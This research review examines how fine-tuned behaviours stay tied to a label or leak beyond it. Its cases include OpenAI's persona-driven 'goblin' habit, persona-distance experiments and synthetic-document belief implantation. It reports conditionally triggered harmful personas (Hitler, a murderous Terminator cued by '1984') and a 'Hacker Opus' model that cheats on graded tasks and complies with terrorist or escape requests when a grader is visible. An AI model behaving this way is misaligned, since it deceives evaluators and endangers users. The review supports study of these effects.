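When the birds are the same, the species can't explain why the answers differ, which leaves the user's name as the obvious cue. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression in which the request for a bird and the name Michael compete to explain the old-fashioned answers. The expected share of the trait in ordinary conversations with Michael is

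$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples with the label, $n_c$ is the number of contrast examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated contrast examples to 1 for closely matched ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the bird request and to the name. The request is a much bigger feature of the prompt than the name, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

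The researchers plot this formula for another of their experiments with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With those values and 600 labelled examples, $L$ is about 3% without contrast examples and 28% with 20,000 closely matched ones. It stays at 3% if the extra examples are unrelated. The formula fits the general pattern of the results but leaves a lot out. GPT-4.1 took on the persona without any contrast examples, which the formula does not predict. The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of their usual optimiser, Qwen3-8B learned the persona but did not tie it to Michael.

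The results are strong evidence that contrary examples can keep an association within a label, although the headline rates overstate how often the persona appeared. A human rater who blindly checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted found a coherent nineteenth-century persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained only scraps of old-fashioned language. In the runs with 5,000 training examples, the researchers also excluded four Qwen models because the persona appeared in at least 10% of answers when the prompt contained no name. The only other names they tested were James and Alice, which had both appeared in training, so the persona might still appear for a user called Mitchell.

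The condition limited the old-fashioned persona to Michael but not to the topic of birds. Michael received old-fashioned answers about immigration and money, although every labelled example had been about birds. No training example showed Michael asking about something else and getting a modern answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have kept the persona to Michael's questions about birds. A developer with a playful persona could have the same problem. Contrast examples from other personas may keep jokes out of those personas while making jokes more common under the playful one, including in replies about a bereavement.

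Fine-tuning can also confine a much more harmful association to a label. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and the model began to behave like Hitler. They then gave those examples distinctive formatting and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the data. This model behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used the formatting.

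Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model sometimes adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The researchers pointed out that the training data gave the model a reason to stay benevolent in 1984, because one character says he has been protecting the heroine since 1973. This is the closest these experiments come to an association overriding the training data. The association sometimes overrode an inference from the data, but no explicit example contradicted it, because the year 1984 never appeared in training.

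## How far the label lies from the model's default persona

Researchers trained models on bird names and sports teams to look for side effects, whereas ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were an accident in a product already in wide use. Training had rewarded them in only one persona, "Nerdy", but they spread beyond it. That persona's system prompt began, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human."

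### Goblins with and without the persona

OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. A larger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced much of it to one persona. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under the persona as elsewhere:

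$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}\approx 78$$

The label still had a strong effect. But responses without the persona were 39 times as numerous as those with it, and they contained a third of the mentions of goblins.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies the model had written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same task. OpenAI also tracked both words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

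Narrowness can make this kind of leak look like an improvement. Suppose training doubled the share of replies with a goblin, from 5% to 10% under the persona and from 0.1% to 0.2% elsewhere. Narrowness, the difference between the two shares, would rise from 4.9 to 9.8 percentage points, even though leakage had doubled. Goblins would still be 50 times as common under the persona as elsewhere.

The rises between releases varied much more by personality. OpenAI's breakdown shows that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, "goblin" mentions increased by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. We would expect roughly this order if the habit spread most easily to personas that resemble the Nerdy one.

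Between the releases, the Nerdy rate grew about 40-fold and the Default rate only 1.6-fold, which is harder to reconcile with the nearly equal rises during training. The two comparisons may measure different things. Releases differ in much more than one reward, and people who choose a nerdy persona may ask more questions about fantasy games. The Efficient and Professional prompts may also discourage metaphors of any kind.

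### How a reward can favour a word it does not target

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that the reward doesn't target. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Give each reply a score $s$, such as 1 if it mentions goblins and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that reply. The change in the average score $T$ is then

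$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If a share $p$ of replies mention goblins, and the step multiplies the probability of those replies by $\bar\omega$ on average, the equation becomes $\Delta T = p(\bar\omega - 1)$. With $p$ at 2% and $\bar\omega$ at 1.1, the share rises to 2.2%. If the model never uses a word, the share of replies containing it can't rise in this way, however large the reward for using it would have been.

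Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When only 10% or 25% were correct, or the training prompts contained no suggestions, its tendency to follow wrong suggestions hardly changed. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, but the equation is an accounting rule and can't forecast a whole training run without further assumptions.

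OpenAI's audit does not establish why replies with goblins scored well. The word itself may have raised the score, or those replies may have been more playful in other ways. Soubki and colleagues describe how a researcher answered a similar question about the long tails of male widowbirds by gluing extra feathers onto some birds. A comparable test for ChatGPT would replace "goblin" with a neutral word in otherwise identical replies and score them again.

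Selection by the reward explains why the habit became more common under the Nerdy prompt, but not why it also became more common without that prompt, where the reward didn't apply. In one simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave each of 512 prompts its own table of probabilities for 16 possible replies. Traits correlated with the reward still became more common, but a training step on one prompt left the tables for all the others unchanged. A language model doesn't keep prompts separate in this way, so the gradient overlap described earlier can spread the habit from one prompt to others.

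### The feedback loop

Reused training data offer a second route. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's replies as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why such a loop can build on itself. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the replies sampled in a batch, and those replies beat the alternatives by an average normalised advantage $\bar A$, the behaviour's log-weight grows by

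$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose reused examples raise the share of replies with goblins from 1% to 2%. The next round of reinforcement learning then starts with twice the push towards goblins, even if the reward is exactly the same.

Reusing replies as training data could also directly weaken the link between the behaviour and the label. If a reply written under the Nerdy prompt mentions goblins and a developer later trains on it with an ordinary prompt, the model is explicitly trained to mention goblins without the persona. OpenAI does not say whether the reused replies kept their original prompts.

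GPT-5.5 provides some evidence for this route. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. The model never launched with the Nerdy persona, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that persona was off. OpenAI retired the persona in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

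The case is good evidence that a behaviour can leak from a persona in a large commercial model. It can't show how much of the leak came from shared weights and how much from reused data, because OpenAI did not train an otherwise identical model without one or the other. It also covers only one persona and a few words, so it provides little evidence about whether mentions of goblins would have spread less from another persona.

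### Measuring a prompt's distance from the default

Zhao and colleagues compared many personas. According to their Persona Hierarchy Model, the default persona influences replies under every system prompt, even one that asks for a different character. If a label evokes something close to the default, fine-tuning changes this shared part of the model and the behaviour spreads. Fine-tuning can instead change something specific to the character when the label evokes a more distant one.

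In a preliminary experiment, system prompts did not fully override the model's default behaviour. Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned without a system prompt to answer "ACCEPT" to harmful requests, went from accepting 0% of them to accepting 100%. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. Conversely, a prompt telling the original model to accept everything raised its rate only to 76.1%.

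To measure a prompt's distance from the default, the researchers placed it before 10,000 web texts and recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each input. If $h_\ell(s, x_i)$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ for system prompt $s$ and text $x_i$, the average over the $N$ texts is the persona vector:

$$\mu_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(s, x_i)$$

The distance compares this vector with the one for $s_0$, the model's format with no added system prompt:

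$$d(s, s_0) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\big[1 - \cos(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a band of middle layers, such as layers 11 to 19 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers calculated the distances before fine-tuning, so a developer could in principle use them to choose a label.

They then taught four behaviours: mentioning goblins, confirming users' wrong answers, cheating on coding tasks and reasoning more briefly. For each behaviour, they trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts, which ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to prompts casting the model as an amnesiac or the echo of an extinct society. They did this with two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, producing 120 fine-tuned models. None was trained on contrast examples.

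Behaviours learned under more distant prompts generally stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a correlation between narrowness and similarity.) The helpful-assistant prompt was a particularly poor label. Qwen mentioned goblins 56.0% of the time under that prompt and 39.4% of the time under other prompts. Llama's rates were 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively.

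These correlations are strong enough to be useful but leave a lot unexplained. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few unusually distant prompts may account for part of the relationship. Narrowness also depends on the behaviour being trained. In the paper's later experiments, training under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9 percentage points for goblins, 26.0 for confirming wrong answers and 18.5 for cheating, even though the prompt's distance was the same in all three cases.

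That distance, only 0.0221, is also hard to interpret. It corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.978, which would mean almost complete leakage in the earlier two-label example, yet the goblins stayed mostly within the label. The persona vectors probably share a large component under every prompt, so small differences in the rest can matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank possible labels, since it can't be used to predict how much a given behaviour will leak.

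The distinction between personas and other labels also helps explain why the meaningless session number confined the behaviour so poorly. Its narrowness was only about 8 points. In the same experiment, a made-up deployment code reached 11.4, a date in 2031 reached 20.5, and a prompt telling the model it was a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemists, reached 39.3. A session number has little to do with the default persona in meaning, but it doesn't give the model a different persona to adopt. A character may therefore be a cleaner label than a serial number, at least in training without contrast examples, though developers might expect the opposite.

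### Which part of the prompt carries the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues next looked for the part of the prompt where each behaviour arose. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same input, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the original's. They did this either at the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation. If the behaviour became less common, the replaced activity must have helped to produce it.

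The effect on goblin mentions depended on how narrow the model was. In narrow models, restoring the original activity at the system prompt substantially reduced the mentions, while restoring it at the assistant's marker had little effect. The model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt showed the reverse. For cheating, restoring activity at the assistant's marker had the larger effect in most models, except the narrower ones, where the system prompt mattered more. In the helpful-assistant model, restoring the marker's activity at a single layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%.

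This suggests a simple reason why some behaviours spread. If fine-tuning changes how a model processes the assistant's marker, the change can affect every conversation, whereas a change mainly to how it processes the words "playful" and "mentor" has no effect when those words are missing. But the result is weaker support for a shared persona. A model whose behaviour depends on a label has to use the label's tokens, so almost any theory of conditional behaviour would predict much the same pattern.

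### Moving a persona towards the default

A correlation might arise because distant prompts are unusual in some other way, so the researchers also tried to change the distance. They trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on a second behaviour under a persona. The second behaviour's narrowness, averaged over three personas, always fell. For example, teaching a model to mention goblins by default lowered its later narrowness for confirming wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The goblin training also moved the personas' vectors closer to the default.

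The largest falls came when both stages taught the same behaviour, but they are partly artefacts. After learning to cheat in the first stage, the model cheated 64.5% of the time under other prompts. The second stage raised this only to 71.0%, so most of the apparent spread came from the first stage. The goblin result is more convincing. Goblins appeared in 46.4% of replies under other prompts after the first stage, and in 68.0% after further training under a persona. Without the first stage, the same persona training left the rate at 0.4%.

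A second experiment changed the distance more directly. The researchers used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to reply under one prompt as it would have under another. They then taught it each behaviour under a persona. The table shows the results for the playful mentor, the persona taken from the first sentence of OpenAI's prompt.

| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, confirming wrong answers | Narrowness, cheating |
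|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Making a persona imitate the model's default persona reduced narrowness in all nine combinations of persona and behaviour tested. For a persona described as a competitor, narrowness for cheating fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the persona and observed the result.

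The last row shows how much narrowness can change for reasons other than distance. It involved two unrelated personas and barely changed the playful mentor's distance. Narrowness for confirming wrong answers still fell by about 9 points, almost half of the fall that came with imitating the default, while narrowness for cheating rose by 7.5. Differences of that size are therefore weak evidence about the effect of distance. The drop in narrowness for cheating from 18.5 to −0.1 is stronger evidence.

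Goblin narrowness fell by only 10.6 points even though the playful mentor lost about 94% of its distance from the default, so distance can't be the only thing that keeps a behaviour within a label. The drop may have been small because goblins suit a playful character and look out of place elsewhere, an association from pretraining that imitating the default on web texts might not remove.

### Why OpenAI's goblins spread further

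Scale explains part of the apparent contradiction between the playful-mentor result and OpenAI's experience, which both concern goblins under the same opening sentence. When Zhao and colleagues used three personas as labels, goblins were about 160 times as common under the label as elsewhere. OpenAI's ratio was about 78, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI counted mentions and Zhao and colleagues counted replies. A researcher who saw OpenAI's ratio in a small experiment might well have called the behaviour narrow. OpenAI noticed the leak because it affected so many responses.

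The training methods also differed. Zhao and colleagues used one round of supervised examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning and then reused some of the model's replies as training data. The two-stage experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that if some goblin replies entered the default persona's training data, later training under the Nerdy persona would start from a model whose default already mentioned goblins, and its effects should spread more widely. Nobody has tested this on ChatGPT, but it would explain why a label confined the behaviour well in a small experiment but less well over several generations of a product. It is also a practical reason to check the default persona's training data before teaching a new persona. Persona-preserving regularization, the penalty that Zhao and colleagues add to protect the default, follows from the same reasoning.

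### When the context is not a system prompt

Zhao and colleagues note that they studied only fixed system prompts. A context can also build up over several turns of conversation or come from a document. Lu and colleagues found that deliberate prompting can move a model away from its default persona, and that the model can also drift away from it in certain kinds of ordinary conversation. A distance calculated from web texts under a fixed prompt may therefore become inaccurate as a conversation continues. The experiments also used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

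An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a large model can confine a behaviour to a context that nobody explicitly labelled. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks in many ways. But it still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape onto the internet. It complied with such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

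Being graded seems to have worked as the label here. That fits the Persona Hierarchy Model if a model taking a test is far from its usual role as an assistant, but Astral Codex Ten doesn't measure that distance. The contrast with small models that cheated under every system prompt is also weaker than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues changed the system prompt but kept the coding tasks, so their models still faced visible tests.

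### Spread between subjects

The distance from a default persona is one way to predict how far a behaviour will spread. Another is the linear relationship in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, which concerns spread between subjects, such as from medical advice to home repairs, rather than between system prompts. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour in the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, the relationship is

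$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.

If $\alpha$ is −1, a behaviour with a rate of 50% in the trained subject has a rate of 16% in the other. Raising the first rate to 98% would then raise the second to about 60% with the earlier slope of 0.63 for the bottom three layers, but only to about 40% with the slope of 0.37 for the top three.

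Most training settings move a model along its line. In Qwen2.5-14B, varying the LoRA rank or the strength of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. A developer who uses such settings to reduce the spread will therefore mostly weaken the behaviour everywhere, much as the penalty on update size did in the two-label example.

The line also has some predictive value for new models. The researchers fitted it to four of their five models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery, and predictions were typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the average. $R^2$ can be especially low when the rate in the other subject hardly varies. For example, OLMo-3-7B's predictions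 from extreme sports to cooking were typically wrong by 14.3 points, but the $R^2$ was −6.81. That model also had an unusually shallow slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four.

Training only the top layers is more promising, but its benefit depends on how strongly the model learns the behaviour. The researchers paired models trained in their top layers with models trained in their bottom layers that gave unsafe advice at nearly the same rate in the trained subject. Across all pairs, the top-layer model's rate in other subjects was lower by a median of about 2 points. When both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained subject, the median difference was 28 points.

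Flattery spread to new subjects about as strongly as it appeared in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers changed. Zhao and colleagues found that confirming wrong answers leaked much more than the goblin behaviour did under the same label. A developer can't assume that a label or set of layers that contains one behaviour will contain another.

It is not yet clear whether the same kind of line connects prompts as well as subjects. OpenAI's nearly equal proportional rises would be compatible with such a line. In the earlier example, where goblins doubled from 5% to 10% of replies under the persona and from 0.1% to 0.2% elsewhere, the slope would be about 0.58. Researchers could test this by training a behaviour to several strengths under each of the 15 system prompts and fitting a line for each. If the Persona Hierarchy Model is right, prompts farther from the default should have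 lower lines or shallower slopes.

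## Teaching a label by description instead of by example

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on examples of the behaviour, but a developer can also train it on descriptions. Instead of collecting playful replies, the company could train its model on articles about its playful persona, hoping the model will act that way when a prompt names the persona. This approach appeals to anyone who wants a narrow condition, because a description can state when the behaviour should and shouldn't occur.

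Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other texts that all take some claim for granted. The researchers discard incoherent or irrelevant texts, then train the target model to predict the remaining texts, much as in pretraining. *Social Priors* (2026) notes that researchers have used the method to teach models facts about the world and their own situation, and claims about how AI systems behave.

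The texts don't have to be convincing. In an experiment described in *Believe It or Not* (2025), Claude improved poor documents one feature at a time, starting with versions that sometimes still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Stating the claim more directly and removing inconsistencies helped a lot. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and attributing them to well-known institutions made little difference.

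### Pangolin and the other chatbots

The idea goes back at least to Berglund, Stickland and colleagues' *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives a country's calling code. The test prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question, but no mention of the chatbot's task. To succeed, the model had to recall the description from training and act on it.

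After training on 300 copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised this to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing their own tasks raised it further to 37%, presumably because the examples taught the model that chatbots behave as described.

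Answering in German as Pangolin is the paper's main illustration, but it was one of the hardest tasks. With the standard prompt and the extra examples, GPT-3 never answered in German as Pangolin, though it always gave the fixed sentence that another chatbot, Quokka, was supposed to repeat. The German answers came in a test that looks harder, where the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a fictional company, so the model had to combine two descriptions. With one wording of this prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, yet the best average over all seven tasks was only 9%. Whether a description worked evidently depended a lot on the task and the exact prompt.

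Models also learned to repeat the descriptions more easily than to follow them. Even the smallest models could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but larger models were better at doing it. If a developer asks a model to describe its playful persona, even a perfect answer is therefore little evidence that the persona will be playful.

Training on descriptions can also help a model find a rewarded behaviour during later reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for writing positive film reviews as Pangolin, with a much larger reward for writing in German. A model first trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, while a model without that training never discovered the larger reward. German also became more common under two other chatbots' names, but the increase was at least roughly ten times smaller.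 The behaviour therefore stayed fairly specific to the Pangolin name, even though the reinforcement learning included no contrast examples.

### Giving Qwen3 a false belief

A 2026 study of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, tested a name as a label more directly. The researchers wanted to know whether the model predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say or has become that character. They trained it on documents in which Qwen3 holds a false belief, with the truth stated alongside. If the model predicts the character, it should repeat the mistake when a prompt tells it that it is Qwen3, and answer correctly otherwise. If it has become a helpful assistant, it should use everything it has learned and answer correctly under any name.

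For each belief, they generated about 20,000 documents averaging 1,000 tokens, and mixed in twice as many ordinary web pages. They trained a LoRA of rank 64 on the mixture for one pass. Five system prompts then served as the test conditions:

- a short statement that the model was Qwen3
- a long, realistic system prompt for Qwen3
- an instruction to role-play as Qwen3
- a short statement that the model was Claude
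- no system prompt

Eight of the 16 test questions asked about Qwen3's mistake and the other eight about the subject itself. The model answered each question four times, and an AI grader scored how strongly the answers expressed the belief.

One set of documents described Qwen3 as wrongly believing that a certain enzyme works without lipoic acid. After training, the model attributed this mistake to Qwen3 under all five prompts. It made the mistake itself most often when told to role-play as Qwen3. It also made the mistake more often when told that it was Qwen3 than when told that it was Claude or given no system prompt.

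The results for other beliefs were less consistent.

| Qwen3's supposed mistake | Harmful to users? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Lipoic acid, and two similar errors in biochemistry | No | Made the mistake more often as Qwen3 than as Claude |
| An error about haemoglobin | No | Rarely made the mistake, even as Qwen3 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from space | No | Made the mistake as often as Claude as it did as Qwen3 |
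| Nickel carbonyl, a toxic gas, forms only in industrial conditions | Yes | Made the mistake less often as Qwen3 than it did with harmless beliefs |
| Errors about diethyl ether and hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Rarely made the mistake as Qwen3 |
| Eating laundry detergent pods is safe | Yes | Rarely made the mistake, except when role-playing |

The Great Wall result fits the pretraining view. The belief is a famous misconception, so the model had probably seen people state it as fact many times before fine-tuning. Another 20,000 documents about it may have strengthened it under every name. This explanation does not apply to the haemoglobin belief, which is the only harmless belief in the study that hardly took hold.

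The weaker effect for harmful beliefs suggests that the model's existing values limit which mistakes it will copy, much as an actor might happily play a fool but refuse to give the audience dangerous advice. Another possible explanation is that the harmful beliefs were less plausible, but the researchers doubted this because earlier work had implanted much stranger claims.

### Documents in the prompt

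The researchers also put the documents in the user's first message instead of training on them. The model then attributed the mistake to Qwen3 but did not make it, whatever the system prompt. This is only weak evidence that a name must be trained in to work as this kind of label, because the message held at most 30,000 tokens of documents, compared with about 20 million in training, and pasting in a pile of articles about an AI's errors is an odd way to start a conversation. The researchers acknowledged that the test was crude. They also found that documents in the prompt sometimes changed the model's general tendencies, such as how readily it refused requests, but not its beliefs.

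### Habits and missing knowledge

Training on documents about Qwen3's habits had similar effects. One set described Qwen3 as refusing harmless questions about China. After training, the model refused to suggest gifts for a funeral in Beijing when told it was Qwen3, but answered helpfully when told it was Claude. Another set described Qwen3 as fond of the name Thorne, and the model then used that name more often as Qwen3.

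A further experiment taught the model real events from 2025 and the fact that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024, so a model predicting Qwen3 should claim not to know about the events. It declined to answer only 5% of the time under the short Qwen3 prompt and 6% under the long one, compared with 2% as Claude and 0% with no system prompt. When told to role-play as Qwen3, it declined 17% of the time. Before it learned the events, it had declined 36% to 56% of the time, so its answers depended much more on whether it knew about the events than on whether Qwen3 was supposed to.

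The researchers considered the study a negative result overall. They had thought a much stronger effect was plausible, and they concluded that the model is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. That seems right for the question they asked. The result is a little more encouraging for a developer interested in labels, because the name changed the model's answers without any examples of the behaviour.

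The mistake was less common with no system prompt, even though the model is Qwen3 whether or not a prompt identifies it as such. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts close to the default persona make poor labels, and the short Qwen3 prompt ends by describing the model as a helpful assistant. One possible reason for the difference is that the documents stated the truth as well as the mistake, which may have worked like a contrast example.

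### Is the name a label or an instruction?

The model might have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as Qwen3 does in the documents. This is a natural reading, because companies train chat models to adopt personas that a system prompt assigns. The high scores for role-play support this explanation, because the role-play prompt gave the instruction explicitly. The researchers thought the explanation very plausible and proposed training the model to believe it is a particular persona, then testing it with no system prompt, which would remove the instruction.

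The distinction matters more for predicting leakage than it does to a company that always uses a system prompt, because a behaviour that depends on following instructions could appear whenever a user asks the model to imitate Qwen3.

Sutradhar and Roger faced the same ambiguity with a different label. They wanted a single model that would treat any statement inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as something it had learned in training. They wrote about 10,000 false facts, generated a few hundred documents for each, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document with its fact in the tag. The training data also included contrast examples, such as ordinary instructions with an empty tag.

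On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model acted on the statement without mentioning the tag 86% of the time. The original model did so 9% of the time, and a version trained on only 100 facts, 65%. A model can therefore learn to act on new content given under a label, provided it has seen the label used with enough different content.

But the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, which suggests that it was following the tag as an instruction. Reinforcement learning against such remarks made them less common. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this also made the remarks a less trustworthy measure, because a model can learn to stop mentioning an instruction while still following it.

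They therefore used a tool that translates activity in the model's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false statement in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the fine-tuned model, they came up about as rarely as for true statements. Even so, the beliefs from the tag were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning when users challenged them. If a similar test on the 32-billion-parameter model turned up such words while it made Qwen3's mistakes, it would more likely be playing a part than holding a belief.

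### Descriptions of AI in general

Pretraining data contain many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. If these portray AIs as treacherous, a model told that it is an AI might act treacherously too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters and varying only the text about AI.

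Their test had 4,174 questions in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI had to choose whether to design its successor to be loyal to its developers or to its own values. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI made one choice or the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The remaining questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

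The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the article questions. Post-training used the same data to turn each model into a chat assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% | 27% |
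| Misaligned AIs added only near the end | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs added only near the end | 6% | 20% | 24% |

Stories of well-behaved AIs greatly reduced misaligned choices, and most of the reduction remained after post-training. It also extended to the textbook questions, where the rate of misaligned choices before post-training fell from 40% to about 6%. Adding stories of badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining had a weaker effect, raising the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and leaving it at 40% on the textbook ones. Yet after post-training, that model chose the misaligned action much less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this may be chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that a model becomes whatever its training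 data describe.

*Alignment Pretraining* also tested whether the effects of post-training wear off when models are trained further on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions. In the later version of the paper, the rates of the behaviours they measured stayed roughly the same throughout training on 728 million tokens. In an early draft, which used much less data, some models had seemed to return to the tendencies they had before post-training. That would have been good evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on behaviour, but the researchers withdrew the claim after the larger test, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

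### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

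The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The differences mostly disappeared on tests less similar to the documents. In seven chat-based tests, including one on deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT, the aligned and misaligned documents usually led to similar scores. The model trained on stories of misaligned AIs did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

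The models trained on either set of documents scored at least as well as the third model on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AIs in the stories behave. Similarly, in Terry's experiment with sports teams, two opposite datasets mostly changed the model in the same direction.

The test is fairly strong evidence that these particular documents have little effect on a modern reasoning model, but weaker evidence against the general approach of training on descriptions of AI behaviour. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, whereas Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion in the models trained on them throughout. OpenAI also added the documents after pretraining and tried only one kind, mostly imagined scenarios. The original questions closely matched the documents and asked only for a choice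 between two options, so much of the original effect could have come from learning which option an AI picks in a familiar story.

### A name compared with a whole category

"AI" is an unusual label because it almost always applies to an assistant. A tester can compare a behaviour under the names Qwen3 and Claude, but both are AI assistants. To measure whether a behaviour leaks beyond the category "AI", a tester would have to ask the model to write as something else, such as a human character. Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI reported such a test, so their results show whether a description affects how an assistant behaves, but not whether the effect is confined to AIs.

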